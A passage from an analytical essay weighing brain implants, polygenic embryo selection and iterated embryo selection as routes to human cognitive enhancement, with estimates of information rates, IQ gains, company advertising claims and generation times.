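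Perkins and colleagues calculated how much each guess reduced the uncertainty about which tone they had played. The information rate averaged 201.9 bits per second in one sheep and 230.1 in the other, nine to ten months after surgery. The rate was highest when each tone lasted about a hundredth of a second. With no gaps between tones, that would be about 100 tones a second and two bits per tone, as much information as identifying one of four equally likely tones without error.

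Paradromics' *Think Fast* also describes a demonstration that represented each letter as a sequence of five tones, with software spelling out the text at the speed of a skilled reader. But the experimenters had chosen the text, and the sheep only had to hear it. A person writing with an implant has to decide what to say and then produce the right brain activity.

The experiment is a fair test of how much information the electrodes can pick up, and the rate rose as Perkins and colleagues used more of them. It provides little evidence of how fast anyone could use the device. Paradromics cautions that the results can't be expected to carry over directly to other uses, but it also advertises the device as more than 20 times as fast as Neuralink's initial results, a figure that compares a sheep's hearing with a person's deliberate clicks.

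### Who receives an implant

Neuralink had 21 participants in its trials by January 2026, all with paralysis or related conditions. Its first study tests whether the implant is safe and whether it lets people paralyzed in all four limbs control devices by thought. Paradromics designed its first long-term human study for people who have little or no intelligible speech because of ALS or a stroke, and safety is the main measure there too. None of these trials is designed to improve thinking ability.

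Some research on healthy people avoids surgery. Meta used a scanner that detects the brain's magnetic fields to record nine volunteers for ten hours each as they typed about 22,000 sentences in total. It then trained software to reconstruct the sentences from the recordings. The goal is to help people who cannot communicate. The software did not give the volunteers a new ability, because they could already type.

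Neuralink plans to explore implants for enhancement once it has shown that they are safe, according to investment researchers at Contrary Research. Starting with patients makes sense because someone who cannot speak has much more to gain from a risky operation than someone who can.

Restoring a lost ability can also bring people into research. Arbaugh has said he is studying neuroscience and pre-calculus, according to Sacra, a business-data company. If he becomes a neuroscientist, he might work on better implants. The implant would have made it easier for him to study and work, but it would not have made him cleverer than he was before his injury.

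### Whether the connection is the bottleneck

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech surveyed tasks involving typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people usually process information at about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister counted only information that changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. An earlier paper, *What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?*, also gives 10 bits per second for a finger-tapping task and for understanding speech through cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve.

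The exact figure depends on what one counts. Paradromics puts transcribed speech at about 40 bits per second, perhaps because it makes less allowance for how predictable sentences are. Even at that rate, speech would use only about a fifth of a connection that can carry 200 bits per second. Zheng and Meister half-jokingly suggest that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of electrodes may eventually be about as fast as talking on the phone.

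The records so far fit this view. The fan site ElonX reports that Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second 133 days after his operation, about double his first score. The record has risen 19% in the roughly two years since. Musk predicted in 2024 that the rate would exceed the world record by orders of magnitude in the following years. He may still be right, but improvement has been much slower since users matched the speed of a computer mouse.

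Bostrom objects that healthy people already have good connections to their computers. The eye sends the brain around 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the cortex is devoted to interpreting them. A scientist can look up a paper and read it without an implant. She could dictate an 8,000-word paper of her own at 75 words a minute in under two hours. An implant a hundred times as fast would cut this to about a minute, but if the research took a year, she would finish less than two hours sooner.

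### Ways an implant might still help

Musk replies that faster communication would feel completely different. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he points out that talking at a tenth of normal speed would be agonising, and asks people to imagine talking 10, 100 or 1,000 times faster. There is probably some room for improvement, since many people play podcasts at higher speeds. But an implant that delivered an hour's lecture in four seconds would be of little use unless it also sped up the listener's understanding, which none of these devices does.

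A more convincing reply is that the figure of 10 bits per second measures what people do, not how much they think. A chess player who considers 30 possible moves for ten minutes and then chooses one has produced about five bits. Helping her move the piece faster would be pointless, but an implant that helped her analyse the position could make her a much better player, even though she would still produce only five bits.

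An implant might add connections between regions of the same brain so that they could exchange information more quickly, but 1,000 electrodes would add very little to the about 200 million nerve fibres that already join the brain's two halves. The implant would have to write signals as well as read them, and the brain would have to learn what the new signals meant.

Living neurons might connect to the brain more densely than wires can. In November 2026 Neuralink received a US patent on an interface made from neurons grown outside the body (Inside BCI, *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface*, 2026). Surgeons would lay these neurons on the surface of the cortex, and the neurons would grow into the brain. The device would send them signals with light and read their activity with a camera or electrodes. The patent describes a design, so it isn't evidence that the neurons would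 improve anyone's thinking.

Scientists have also linked two people's brains, though only in a very simple way. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* describes a computer game in which one player could see incoming rockets but couldn't fire at them. The other player, about a mile away, had the controls but couldn't see the screen. Electrodes on the first player's scalp detected the decision to fire, and a magnetic pulse to the second player's brain passed it on, though it would have been much easier to do this by phone.

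Memory prostheses act more directly on thinking. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported an experiment on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential to forming memories. They identified the patterns of activity that went with each patient's successful recall, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns, which improved short-term recall by roughly a third. If this also worked in healthy people and over years of study, it could lighten the burden of knowledge by helping students remember more of what they learn. But the patients still had to learn the material themselves, and many people with epilepsy have poor memories to begin with, so the device may have repaired a deficit.

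### An improved human, or an AI with a human attached?

The most ambitious proposal is to connect the brain to a strong AI. Musk wants to do this with Neuralink's electrodes. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to use ultrasound and engineered molecules instead, which would avoid putting hardware in brain tissue.

The AI could make up for a slow connection by predicting what the user wants. Neuralink has demonstrated a simple version of this, in which the software predicts the target and moves the cursor straight to it. But the better the AI is at predicting, the less an implant adds. A scientist can type a one-line request to an AI agent that then works on it for a day. Her typing speed hardly matters, because her time goes into deciding what to ask for and checking the result, which a faster connection does not do for her.

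It is also unclear whether the scientist or the AI would be doing the thinking in such a pair. One test is to disconnect the AI. If the scientist is still better at designing experiments than she was before, her own ability has improved, as it would have if she had learned algebra. If she is no better than before, the AI was a tool. Another test is to replace her with someone less able. If the results are just as good, she was contributing very little.

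In the mid-2000s, people working with chess programs could beat programs playing alone. The programs kept improving while their human partners stayed about the same, and eventually the partners had almost nothing to add. A brain implant would not have changed this, because the players could already enter their moves easily and no longer had better ones to suggest.

Someone who accepts Chalmers's idea of the extended mind could object that the disconnection test is unfair. Nobody judges a person's intelligence by removing her visual cortex, and perhaps nobody should judge it by disconnecting an AI that feels like part of her own thinking. She might also direct the AI towards goals it would not have chosen, which could be very valuable even if the AI did all the technical work. That would be a reason to keep people in charge, but it would not show that they had become more capable.

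### How long a device cycle takes

Neuralink began work in 2016 and implanted its first device in a person in January 2024. In November 2025, the device was still in an early feasibility study and had not entered the larger trial that regulators require for approval. The first full cycle of design, animal tests, surgery and human trials will therefore take at least about ten years. Surgery takes up little of that time. Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient, went home the day after his operation.

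Later versions should take less time, since Neuralink already has a surgical robot and experience with regulators. Musk also plans high-volume production and almost fully automated operations, according to Medical Design and Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants*. That would get implants to more people, but engineers would still have to wait to find out how long a new design lasts. Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, found that most of the older implants they studied in 14 people kept working for up to 7.3 years, and it would take just as long to learn whether a new kind of electrode does the same.

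Software improves much faster. Soon after Arbaugh's operation, some of the threads pulled out of his brain, and his score fell to about 2 bits per second. Neuralink's engineers changed the decoder and the user interface, and within weeks he was scoring around 8. But software can only make better use of the signals the electrodes pick up.

New hardware would usually require another operation, and Musk has said that Arbaugh may get an upgrade or a second implant. If a new version came out every ten years, a researcher who got her first implant at 30 could get her fourth at 60. Those upgrades would form a self-improvement loop only if each implant made her better at developing the next, and a faster cursor would barely improve her ability to do that.

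## How many IQ points embryo selection adds in one generation

Embryo selection means choosing among embryos by their genes, without editing them. People keep those genes for life, whereas a brain implant may need replacing every ten years. Couples who go through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and want only one child, so someone has to choose. Doctors used to pick the embryo that looked healthiest, and later they began testing for serious genetic disorders. In 2021 the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby whose parents had chosen among embryos using polygenic scores for health, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Two other American companies, Herasight and Nucleus Genomics, now also predict IQ.

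### How a polygenic score works

People's DNA differs at millions of places. At each one, a person can have zero, one or two copies of a particular variant, because everyone inherits one set of chromosomes from each parent. No common variant has much effect on intelligence by itself. To find the small effects, researchers run genome-wide association studies, which use DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people to estimate how much higher or lower people score for each copy of each variant.

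A polygenic score multiplies each estimated effect by the number of copies and adds up the results:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

where x is the number of copies of a variant and β is its estimated effect. Suppose there were only three variants, with effects of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1 per copy. An embryo with two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third would score 0.5. A sibling with one copy of each would score 0.4. Nucleus's IQ score uses about 7 million variants.

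The hard part is estimating each variant's effect. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant that does nothing can seem to have the effect of one beside it. Software has to work out how much of the effect comes from each variant and shrink any estimates that might be due to chance. The laboratory also has to read each embryo's DNA from only five to ten cells, taken from the part that will become the placenta.

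### Why the comparison has to be between siblings

A genome-wide study finds genetic variants that are correlated with high test scores, whether or not they cause them. Suppose a variant that has no effect on the brain is common in a rich region with good schools. People who carry it will have higher scores on average, so the study will wrongly conclude that it raises scores. Parents can cause a similar error. A mother whose genes make her a keen reader may fill the house with books, which helps all her children, including those who did not inherit those genes.

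None of this helps a couple choose an embryo, because all their embryos would have the same parents and grow up in much the same home. The couple need to know how well the score predicts differences among their own children. Researchers can find out by comparing adult siblings, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of each gene at random. The within-family effect is how many standard deviations higher a sibling's ability is, on average, for each standard deviation by which their polygenic score is higher.

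In April 2026, Herasight's researchers published their estimate of this effect for the company's IQ score. They used 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers, and 736 pairs from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows American children. They had built the score without data from these siblings.

In UK Biobank, the effect was 0.406 without accounting for family ties and 0.355 between siblings, or about 88% as large. Among the American children, it was 0.380 and 0.363, but that sample is too small to tell how much weaker the effect is between siblings. The score explained 16.4% of the variation in test results across UK Biobank, while earlier scores explained no more than 10%.

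The researchers then corrected for test error. The UK Biobank test has only 13 questions, and people's scores on two attempts correlate at about 0.61. Random error in the scores therefore makes the link between genes and ability look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the effect by the square root of that correlation, which raises 0.355 to 0.456. Combining this with the corrected American result gives 0.448, with a margin of error of about 0.05.

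The correction is reasonable because parents care about a child's ability, not luck on a short test. But it assumes that the errors are unrelated to genes, and the corrected figure still applies to verbal and numerical reasoning rather than general intelligence. The researchers also used several different tests to estimate the effect on general intelligence itself, and got about 0.44 in both groups. That makes 0.448 more believable, with 0.355 as a cautious alternative.

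The score itself is harder to judge because Herasight has not published the full method for building it. All three of the journal's reviewers originally asked for the details, but the researchers refused because the company sells the score. Two reviewers accepted this, and the third strongly recommended rejecting the paper. The journal published it with an editor's note warning that nobody can independently verify the headline accuracy without the algorithm. All the authors work for Herasight and own shares in it, and the company paid for the research. Herasight's own *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* says to customers that it is hard to know whether results are meaningful unless companies are open about their methods.

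Outsiders can check some of the work, because the researchers also built a second score from published data with a standard method. That score also kept most of its predictive power between siblings. So there is better evidence that predictive power drops modestly within families than there is for the exact figure of 0.448.

### From the effect to IQ points

The gain for a couple depends on how much their embryos' scores vary. In a population that mates at random, half the genetic variance is between families and half is within them. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the scores of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation about 0.71 (1/√2) times the population's.

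It also depends on how many embryos they have. If someone draws ten numbers at random from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest will be 1.54 on average. With five numbers it will be 1.16. If i stands for this expected maximum, the average gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain in IQ points = i × (1/√2) × effect × 15

With ten embryos and an effect of 0.448, this comes to 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.448 × 15, or about 7.3 points.

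| Embryos | i | Gain if the effect is 0.448 | Gain if the effect is 0.355 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.9 | 9.4 |

A gain of 7.3 points would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. The gain is more than twice the average effect of methylphenidate and, unlike the drug's effect, would last.

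Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Going from ten embryos to twenty adds only about 1.6 IQ points, and few couples could get twenty. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes the small number of embryos as a key bottleneck, and this limit is one reason Herasight is interested in making eggs in the laboratory.

More accurate scores would help, but this also has a limit. Recent whole-genome studies suggest that DNA differences could explain 33% to 40% of the variation in cognitive ability. The effect in the formula is the square root of the share of variation that a score explains, so doubling that share raises the gain by only 41%. A perfect score that captured 40% would have an effect of about 0.63, and the best of ten embryos would then gain about 10 points.

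### Embryos that do not become children

The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, but the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) points out that nothing guarantees this. If the first embryo doesn't implant or the pregnancy fails, the couple have to use their second choice, and so on down the list.

If each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, whatever the embryo's score, a couple who start with ten embryos gain an average of 5.3 points instead of 7.3, and a couple with five gain 3.1 instead of 5.5. With the uncorrected effect, the gains are 4.2 and 2.5. The reduction is large because selection only works among the embryos that would lead to a birth, so ten embryos give about the same gain as five that are certain to succeed.

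Most parents care about things besides IQ. If a couple with ten embryos give equal weight to the IQ score and an unrelated health score, the gain on each is about 71% of what it would be if they selected on that score alone. After also accounting for the failed transfers, the IQ gain is a bit under 4 points.

### What the companies advertise

Nucleus advertises a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, about twice what the formula gives. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this is the expected gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. But parents who don't buy the test will choose without regard to IQ, so their embryo's expected score is the average of the ten. By Nucleus's own method, choosing the highest-scoring embryo gains about 7.2 points over that average.

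The 14.3 is consistent with the formula. Nucleus reports that its score explained about 19% of the variation in ability among relatives in UK Biobank. The square root of 0.19 is 0.44, which gives a gap of about 14.2 points between the best and worst of ten embryos, and 10.8 between the best and worst of five. Nucleus also advertises 10.8 for five. So Nucleus probably calculated correctly and chose to advertise the more impressive comparison.

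Herasight measures its advertised gains against an average embryo. Its online calculator has shown gains of 5.3 to 9 points, depending on the number of embryos. The formula gives 5.5 points for five embryos and 8.9 for twenty.

Agreement between two companies that sell the same service is not independent confirmation, especially since both tested their scores on UK Biobank. When Herasight launched its service in 2025, it accused Nucleus of exaggerating the accuracy of its scores. Some of Nucleus's scores were five to ten years old and came from public catalogues that listed much lower accuracy. At the time, Nucleus estimated that selecting embryos with its IQ score would add about one point. Its estimate has risen about sevenfold in little more than a year.

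In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found that the evidence did not show that Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus is appealing, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) shows that the company was still offering to predict intelligence in December.

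The regulator's finding is compatible with a real average gain. If the effect is 0.448 and siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the higher-scoring of any two embryos would grow up to have the higher IQ about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice were random. Many parents who pay for selection will therefore have a less intelligent child than they would have had otherwise, without ever knowing it.

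### The critics' estimates

Karavani and colleagues concluded in 2019 that choosing embryos for traits such as intelligence had limited use. They expected selection using the genetic scores available then to add about 2.5 IQ points, and found that the gain would grow only slowly with the number of embryos. Data from large families supported their calculations.

Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, reached a similar conclusion in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The best IQ score he knew of explained 4.9% of the variation, and he estimated that using it to choose among ten embryos would add about 3.5 points. Based on a large study of siblings, he took 14% as the most that any such score could explain within families, which gave a maximum gain of 6 points. For comparison, he notes that people's results differ by an average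 of 8 points when they retake an IQ test after a month.

The formula also reproduces Gusev's figures, giving 3.6 points for an effect of √0.049 and 6.1 for an effect of √0.14. The critics and the companies therefore calculate the gain the same way, but disagree about how well the scores predict and whether the gain is worth having.

Part of the disagreement about prediction is out of date. If Herasight's result is right, its score explains about 12.6% (0.355 squared) of the variation between siblings before any correction, close to Gusev's maximum of 14%. Most of the remaining difference comes from test error, because Gusev's maximum applies to test results rather than underlying ability. If those tests were as unreliable as UK Biobank's, the maximum for ability would be about 23%, and the gain with ten embryos could reach 7.8 points.

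Gusev would still call 6 or 7 points small, and he recommends education as a better way to raise IQ. But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimate that each extra year of education adds about 1.2 points, based on studies that adjusted for earlier test scores, or about 2.1, based on studies of school-leaving laws. Adding 6 points would therefore take roughly three to five more years of education. Parents could also combine the two, since a child from a selected embryo can still get more education.

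### Doubts about the within-family effect

Gusev has more serious doubts about whether a simple formula can describe a trait like intelligence. If people tend to marry partners of similar intelligence for partly genetic reasons, a couple's embryos will resemble one another more than the formula assumes, and the gain will be smaller. He also thinks it is optimistic to assume ten healthy embryos.

In other studies, scores lost more of their accuracy within families than Herasight's did. Herasight's researchers cite one from 2025, and Gusev says that large losses are common for cognitive and behavioural traits. If the corrected effect fell by half between siblings instead of by an eighth, the best of ten embryos would gain a little over 4 points. Herasight left data on years of education out of its score because education scores lose much of their accuracy within families. That may be why its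 score did better, but someone outside the company would have to repeat the test to make sure.

How well a score predicts IQ also depends on ancestry. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects that most of the research has involved people of Western European descent. Variants that sit next to each other in one population may not do so in another, so a score can be based on the wrong ones. Among the American children, the effect of Herasight's score was 66% as large for African Americans as for European Americans, and 59% as large for East Asian Americans, of whom there were only 136. If the within-family effect shrinks by the same proportion, a gain of 7.3 points becomes 4.8 for African Americans and 4.3 for East Asian Americans.

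Gusev discusses a strange finding from a 2022 UK Biobank study by Young and colleagues. They compared the effect of variants that children had inherited with the apparent effect of variants that their parents carried but had not passed on. For cognitive ability, the correlation between the two effects was −0.59, meaning that variants that seemed to help the people who had them tended to have the opposite apparent effect on people whose parents had them.

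Volunteers for medical research aren't typical of the population, which can distort results like this. But Young and colleagues simulated a strong distortion, and it produced a correlation of only −0.26. Gusev doubts that parents' genes work in reverse. He thinks unknown errors are affecting the scores, possibly in ways that carry over between generations. Comparing siblings avoids most of the problem for a single generation. But a self-improvement loop needs lasting gains, and if the pattern were real, part of the gain in selected children could disappear in their own children.

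### Trade-offs with other traits

Many variants affect more than one trait, so selecting for IQ will change other traits too. In the studies that The Infinitesimal cites, variants that go with higher IQ also tend to go with autism (a genetic correlation of 0.21) and with lower conscientiousness (−0.25). Selecting for years of education looks riskier. Gusev estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos for education would make bipolar disorder about 1.4 times as likely. For a condition that affects one person in 100, that would mean 0.4 extra cases per 100 children.

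The link with conscientiousness may matter most for research, which takes years of careful work. If half the variation in IQ and 40% of the variation in conscientiousness is genetic, selection that raised IQ by 7.3 points would lower conscientiousness by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. This drop is about a fifth the size of the IQ gain, so it would probably cancel only part of the benefit.

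Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that if a child did brilliantly at school and got into Harvard, hardly any parents would worry that her intelligence put her at slightly higher risk of anorexia. Selection only picks from combinations of genes that a couple's children could have had anyway, so he sees no reason to worry more about an intelligent child who came from a chosen embryo. He also points out that the genetic risks of most diseases are either unrelated or go up and down together. His reply assumes that genes which raise IQ have no worse side effects than other causes of high IQ. Alexander considers the objection that their side effects might be worse, but says he has never heard anyone seriously make it. He adds that in most studies the genes behind good traits seem to have the good effects one would expect.

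Alexander discloses that he has used Herasight's service on his own embryos and that he began the article because the company asked him to write about its research. He warns that the article probably reflects Herasight's point of view better than its competitors'.

Herasight's researchers checked 20 psychological traits in the American children and found mostly favorable associations with higher polygenic scores for IQ. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD and, if anything, slightly fewer autistic traits. But the researchers did not compare siblings in this part of the study, so the children with high scores may have done better because they came from better-off families.

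Between siblings, each additional standard deviation of polygenic score was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more education and 0.16 standard deviations higher occupational status, but with no detectable difference in happiness. This is some evidence that the score predicts more than test results. Academics had some of the highest average scores of any occupation, but that comparison was between unrelated people. Nobody has tested whether the sibling with the higher score does better research.

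### Professional opposition

ASRM (2025) concluded that polygenic screening of embryos is not ready for clinical use, even for diseases. It wants better evidence that screening is safe and effective, and it considers selection for traits such as intelligence to be outside reproductive medicine. European and psychiatric genetics societies have also objected. *Want a tall, smart child?* (Polyakov, 2026) argues that the benefits are probably minimal and that the risks are real. A Live Science opinion article (2026) adds that no agreed standard exists for how accurate a score must be before companies use it on embryos.

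Alexander is scornful of some of these objections. The psychiatric geneticists warned that some people with high risk scores stay healthy and some with low scores fall ill, which is true of any prediction about risk. He also thinks it is reasonable to assume that a score which works for adult siblings will work for embryos, since nobody could prove it without following selected children for decades. That is fair, but the lack of proof is a good reason for companies to describe their figures as forecasts. Porneso (2026) observes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that the arrival of these companies has exposed a divide among scientists too.

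### Price and uptake

In 2025 Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 to screen five embryos for disease risks. Nucleus's service cost $9,249 and Herasight's $53,250. These prices didn't include IVF, which cost about $15,000 a round. Alexander calculated that 6 IQ points might add about $160,000 to earnings over a forty-year career. This estimate is generous because it treats a dollar in forty years as equal to a dollar today.

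Not every company sells IQ predictions. WYSU (2026) reports that Orchid Health calculates only health risks, while Nucleus even estimates whether a child will be left-handed. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses companies like Herasight of pressuring parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

Many people seem willing to use such services. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were open to screening embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two hypothetical embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. The choice was easier than a real one, because nobody had to pay or go through IVF.

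The need for IVF is likely to limit uptake of embryo selection for longer than the price of the genetic test. IVF involves weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation to collect the eggs, it often fails, and its price in the United States has hardly fallen in 25 years. Only 2% to 3% of American babies come from IVF. If selection raised the IQ of every one of those babies by 5 points, the average IQ of American newborns would rise by about an eighth of a point.

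## How long one human generation takes and whether it can be shortened

A laboratory can score a couple's embryos within weeks, but a child born from the embryo they choose will need about thirty years to become a scientist. If the loop relies on that child to help improve the selection method, its generation time includes those thirty years.

### From embryo to researcher

Suppose an American couple choose an embryo in December 2026, and their daughter becomes a biologist at the usual pace. Her timetable would look roughly like this:

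| Stage | Age | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 0 | 2027 |
| Leaving school | 18 | 2046 |
| Bachelor's degree | 22 | 2050 |
| Start of doctorate | about 25 | 2052 |
| End of doctorate | about 30 | 2058 |
| Likeliest years for a major discovery | late 30s and 40s | about 2065 to 2077 |

The ages for the doctorate come from NCSES's *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients*, a table of US government statistics for 2024. The median age of people who earned doctorates in biology that year was 30.4, and they had typically started 5.8 years earlier. The median was 29.3 in mathematics and the physical sciences, and 34.4 in the health sciences. Doctoral students do research, so the daughter might make her first useful contribution in the mid-2050s, a few years before she graduates.

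A researcher would probably do her best work in her thirties or forties. The economist Benjamin Jones found that most Nobel laureates and great inventors did the work that made them famous at those ages, and that the average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

An exceptionally able child could finish sooner. A few people have earned doctorates at about 20, but even at that pace the daughter would not finish until about 2048. Families and universities can shorten her schooling, but nobody knows how to halve the time a child's brain takes to mature.

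Parents could choose embryos every year, so once the first selected children had grown up, new groups would start research every year rather than every thirty years. While those first children were growing up, ordinary scientists would keep improving the method. But the loop would not start before the 2050s, because until then none of the improvements would come from people whom embryo selection had made cleverer.

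### The pace of natural selection

Geneticists usually define a generation as the average age of parents when their children are born. Richard Wang and colleagues estimated in 2023 that this age had averaged about 27 years over the past 250,000 years. *Different historical generation intervals in human populations* estimated generation lengths from the DNA that people inherited from Neanderthals, which breaks into shorter pieces with each generation. It found large differences between populations across Eurasia and the Americas that seem to have lasted for tens of thousands of years. A turn of the human loop takes slightly longer than an average generation because it includes the time needed to earn a doctorate, which people don't need before having children.

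Natural selection changes very little in one generation. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that the average polygenic score for education had fallen by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade in Iceland, where people with higher scores had fewer children. At that rate, it falls by 0.027 standard deviations in 27 years. A couple who choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos raise their child's score by about 1.1 standard deviations, which is about 40 times as large a change. This comparison makes embryo selection look more powerful than it is, because changing one child's score is much easier than changing a whole country's average.

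British data show similarly slow changes. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* examined 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 people in UK Biobank and found that several shifted by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births. Emigration or differences in who volunteered for the study may explain some of these shifts.

The direction of selection can also change. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* found a long-term rise in the genetic score for years of schooling, whereas that score has recently fallen in Iceland. Nobody went to school for most of the period studied, so it is unclear which trait selection was favouring. The same variants are also associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, and selection may have favoured them for that reason.

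### Several generations before a birth

Iterated embryo selection would fit several generations of deliberate selection into a few years. Carl Shulman described the current version in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an online encyclopedia entry. Animal breeders had already proposed something similar for cattle under the name "whizzogenetics", and the bioethicist Sparrow (2013) called the human version "in vitro eugenics". Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 paper sets out the procedure in four steps, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces:

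1. Scientists read the DNA of a batch of embryos and pick the ones with the best polygenic scores.
2. They take stem cells, which can still develop into many kinds of cell, from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm. Shulman and Bostrom envisaged that this would take six months or less.
3. They fertilise the new eggs with the new sperm to make another batch of embryos.
4. They repeat the cycle until the genetic change is large enough, and only then transfer an embryo to a womb.

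Repeating the cycle takes far fewer embryos than choosing from one bigger batch to reach a similar gain. By the formula for a single generation, the best of 1,000 embryos from one couple would gain about 15 IQ points, only twice as much as the best of ten. Two rounds of choosing the best of ten could add almost as much with about 30 embryos, because the second round starts from parents who have already gained 7 points, and it can combine useful variants from different families.

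If each round took a year, six rounds would take six years. The child would need another 30 years to grow up and train, so the whole process would take 36 years, compared with 180 years for six ordinary generations of 30 years each.

A year is a more cautious assumption than six months. In Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries*, a researcher says laboratory-grown ovarian tissue takes several months to form follicles, the small sacs in which eggs develop. The eggs then have to mature.

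Iterated selection saves 144 years in this example, but it does not shorten a turn of the loop. The same unimproved scientists carry out all six rounds, and the first improved person still cannot help them for 36 years. The method increases the gain per turn and makes the generation time slightly longer than a single round would.

### Why the later rounds add less

If each of the six rounds added 7.3 points, the total would be about 44. But later rounds would add less, because selection works only on differences between embryos and gradually uses them up. Once every embryo has two copies of a useful variant, selecting for that variant adds nothing more.

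Choosing only a few parents uses up genetic variation much faster. In the extreme case, a laboratory keeps the best two embryos from each batch and crosses them, so every cross is between a brother and a sister. After six such crosses, only about 27% of the original variation would remain. The spread of scores within a batch scales with the square root of this figure, so it would be about half as wide, and a round that once added 7.3 points would add 3.8. The embryos would also be far more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful variant.

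Shulman and Bostrom suggest starting with many donors or using some of the selection to remove harmful variants. Both have drawbacks, because a laboratory that keeps more embryos from each batch has to accept some with lower scores, and selecting for health leaves less room to select for intelligence.

The children would also be less closely related to the couple who raise them. The writer Gwern Branwen guesses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that a programme might cost between $1 million and $100 million, too much to repeat for every couple. A woman could use her own egg with sperm from the programme, but the child would then get only about half the gain.

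The predictions also become less reliable with each round. Researchers build polygenic scores from data on existing people, almost none of whom are five or more standard deviations above average. The scores assume that each variant adds the same amount whatever other variants a person has. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, say that studies of people and breeding experiments mostly support this assumption, but they warn that a very large change in one trait could harm others, or even leave an embryo unable to survive.

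Farm animals give some idea of what to expect. Modern meat chickens grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s, so the effects of genes can keep adding up far outside the original range. But the birds also have more leg and heart problems, which breeders could see because they raised every generation. In iterated embryo selection, nobody grows up until the last round is over. If higher scores became linked to something harmful in the third round, the scientists would keep selecting for it without knowing.

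### Eggs from skin and blood

The main technical obstacle is in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory. It already works in mice. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs. The eggs produced healthy pups that lived normal lifespans and had pups of their own.

A team at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) tried a different method with human cells. Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells* describes the experiment, published in September 2025. Most human cells have 46 chromosomes in 23 pairs, while an egg has one chromosome from each pair. The team replaced the nucleus of a donated egg with the nucleus of a skin cell and fertilised the result. In mice, this had been enough to make the egg discard half its chromosomes. The human eggs also needed a chemical called roscovitine,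 and with it they discarded chromosomes more or less at random. One embryo had 23 chromosomes from the sperm and 25 from the skin cell, with some chromosomes doubled and others missing.

The team made 82 eggs, and 9% of them developed for six days after fertilisation, according to Axios' *Scientists turn human skin cells into "functional" eggs* (2025). None of the embryos had the right chromosomes. Even if the team fixes this, each new egg will use up a donated one, so the method will not provide the large supply of eggs that iterated selection needs.

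It is also unclear whether the wait is getting shorter. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, who leads the work, said in a statement from OHSU (2022) that it would probably take a decade to be ready. Three years later, his colleague Paula Amato said clinical trials were at least a decade away.

Conception, a Californian company, starts from stem cells as Hayashi did. In June 2026 it announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and then into "mini-ovaries" containing early human eggs. These eggs had begun meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes, but nobody can fertilise them yet. *Securing Maternal Identity*, an October 2026 article about Jewish law and fertility treatment, notes that no one has a complete system that doctors could use to make human eggs or sperm. Another start-up, Ovelle Bio, is developing a method from Harvard,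 according to the Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish*.

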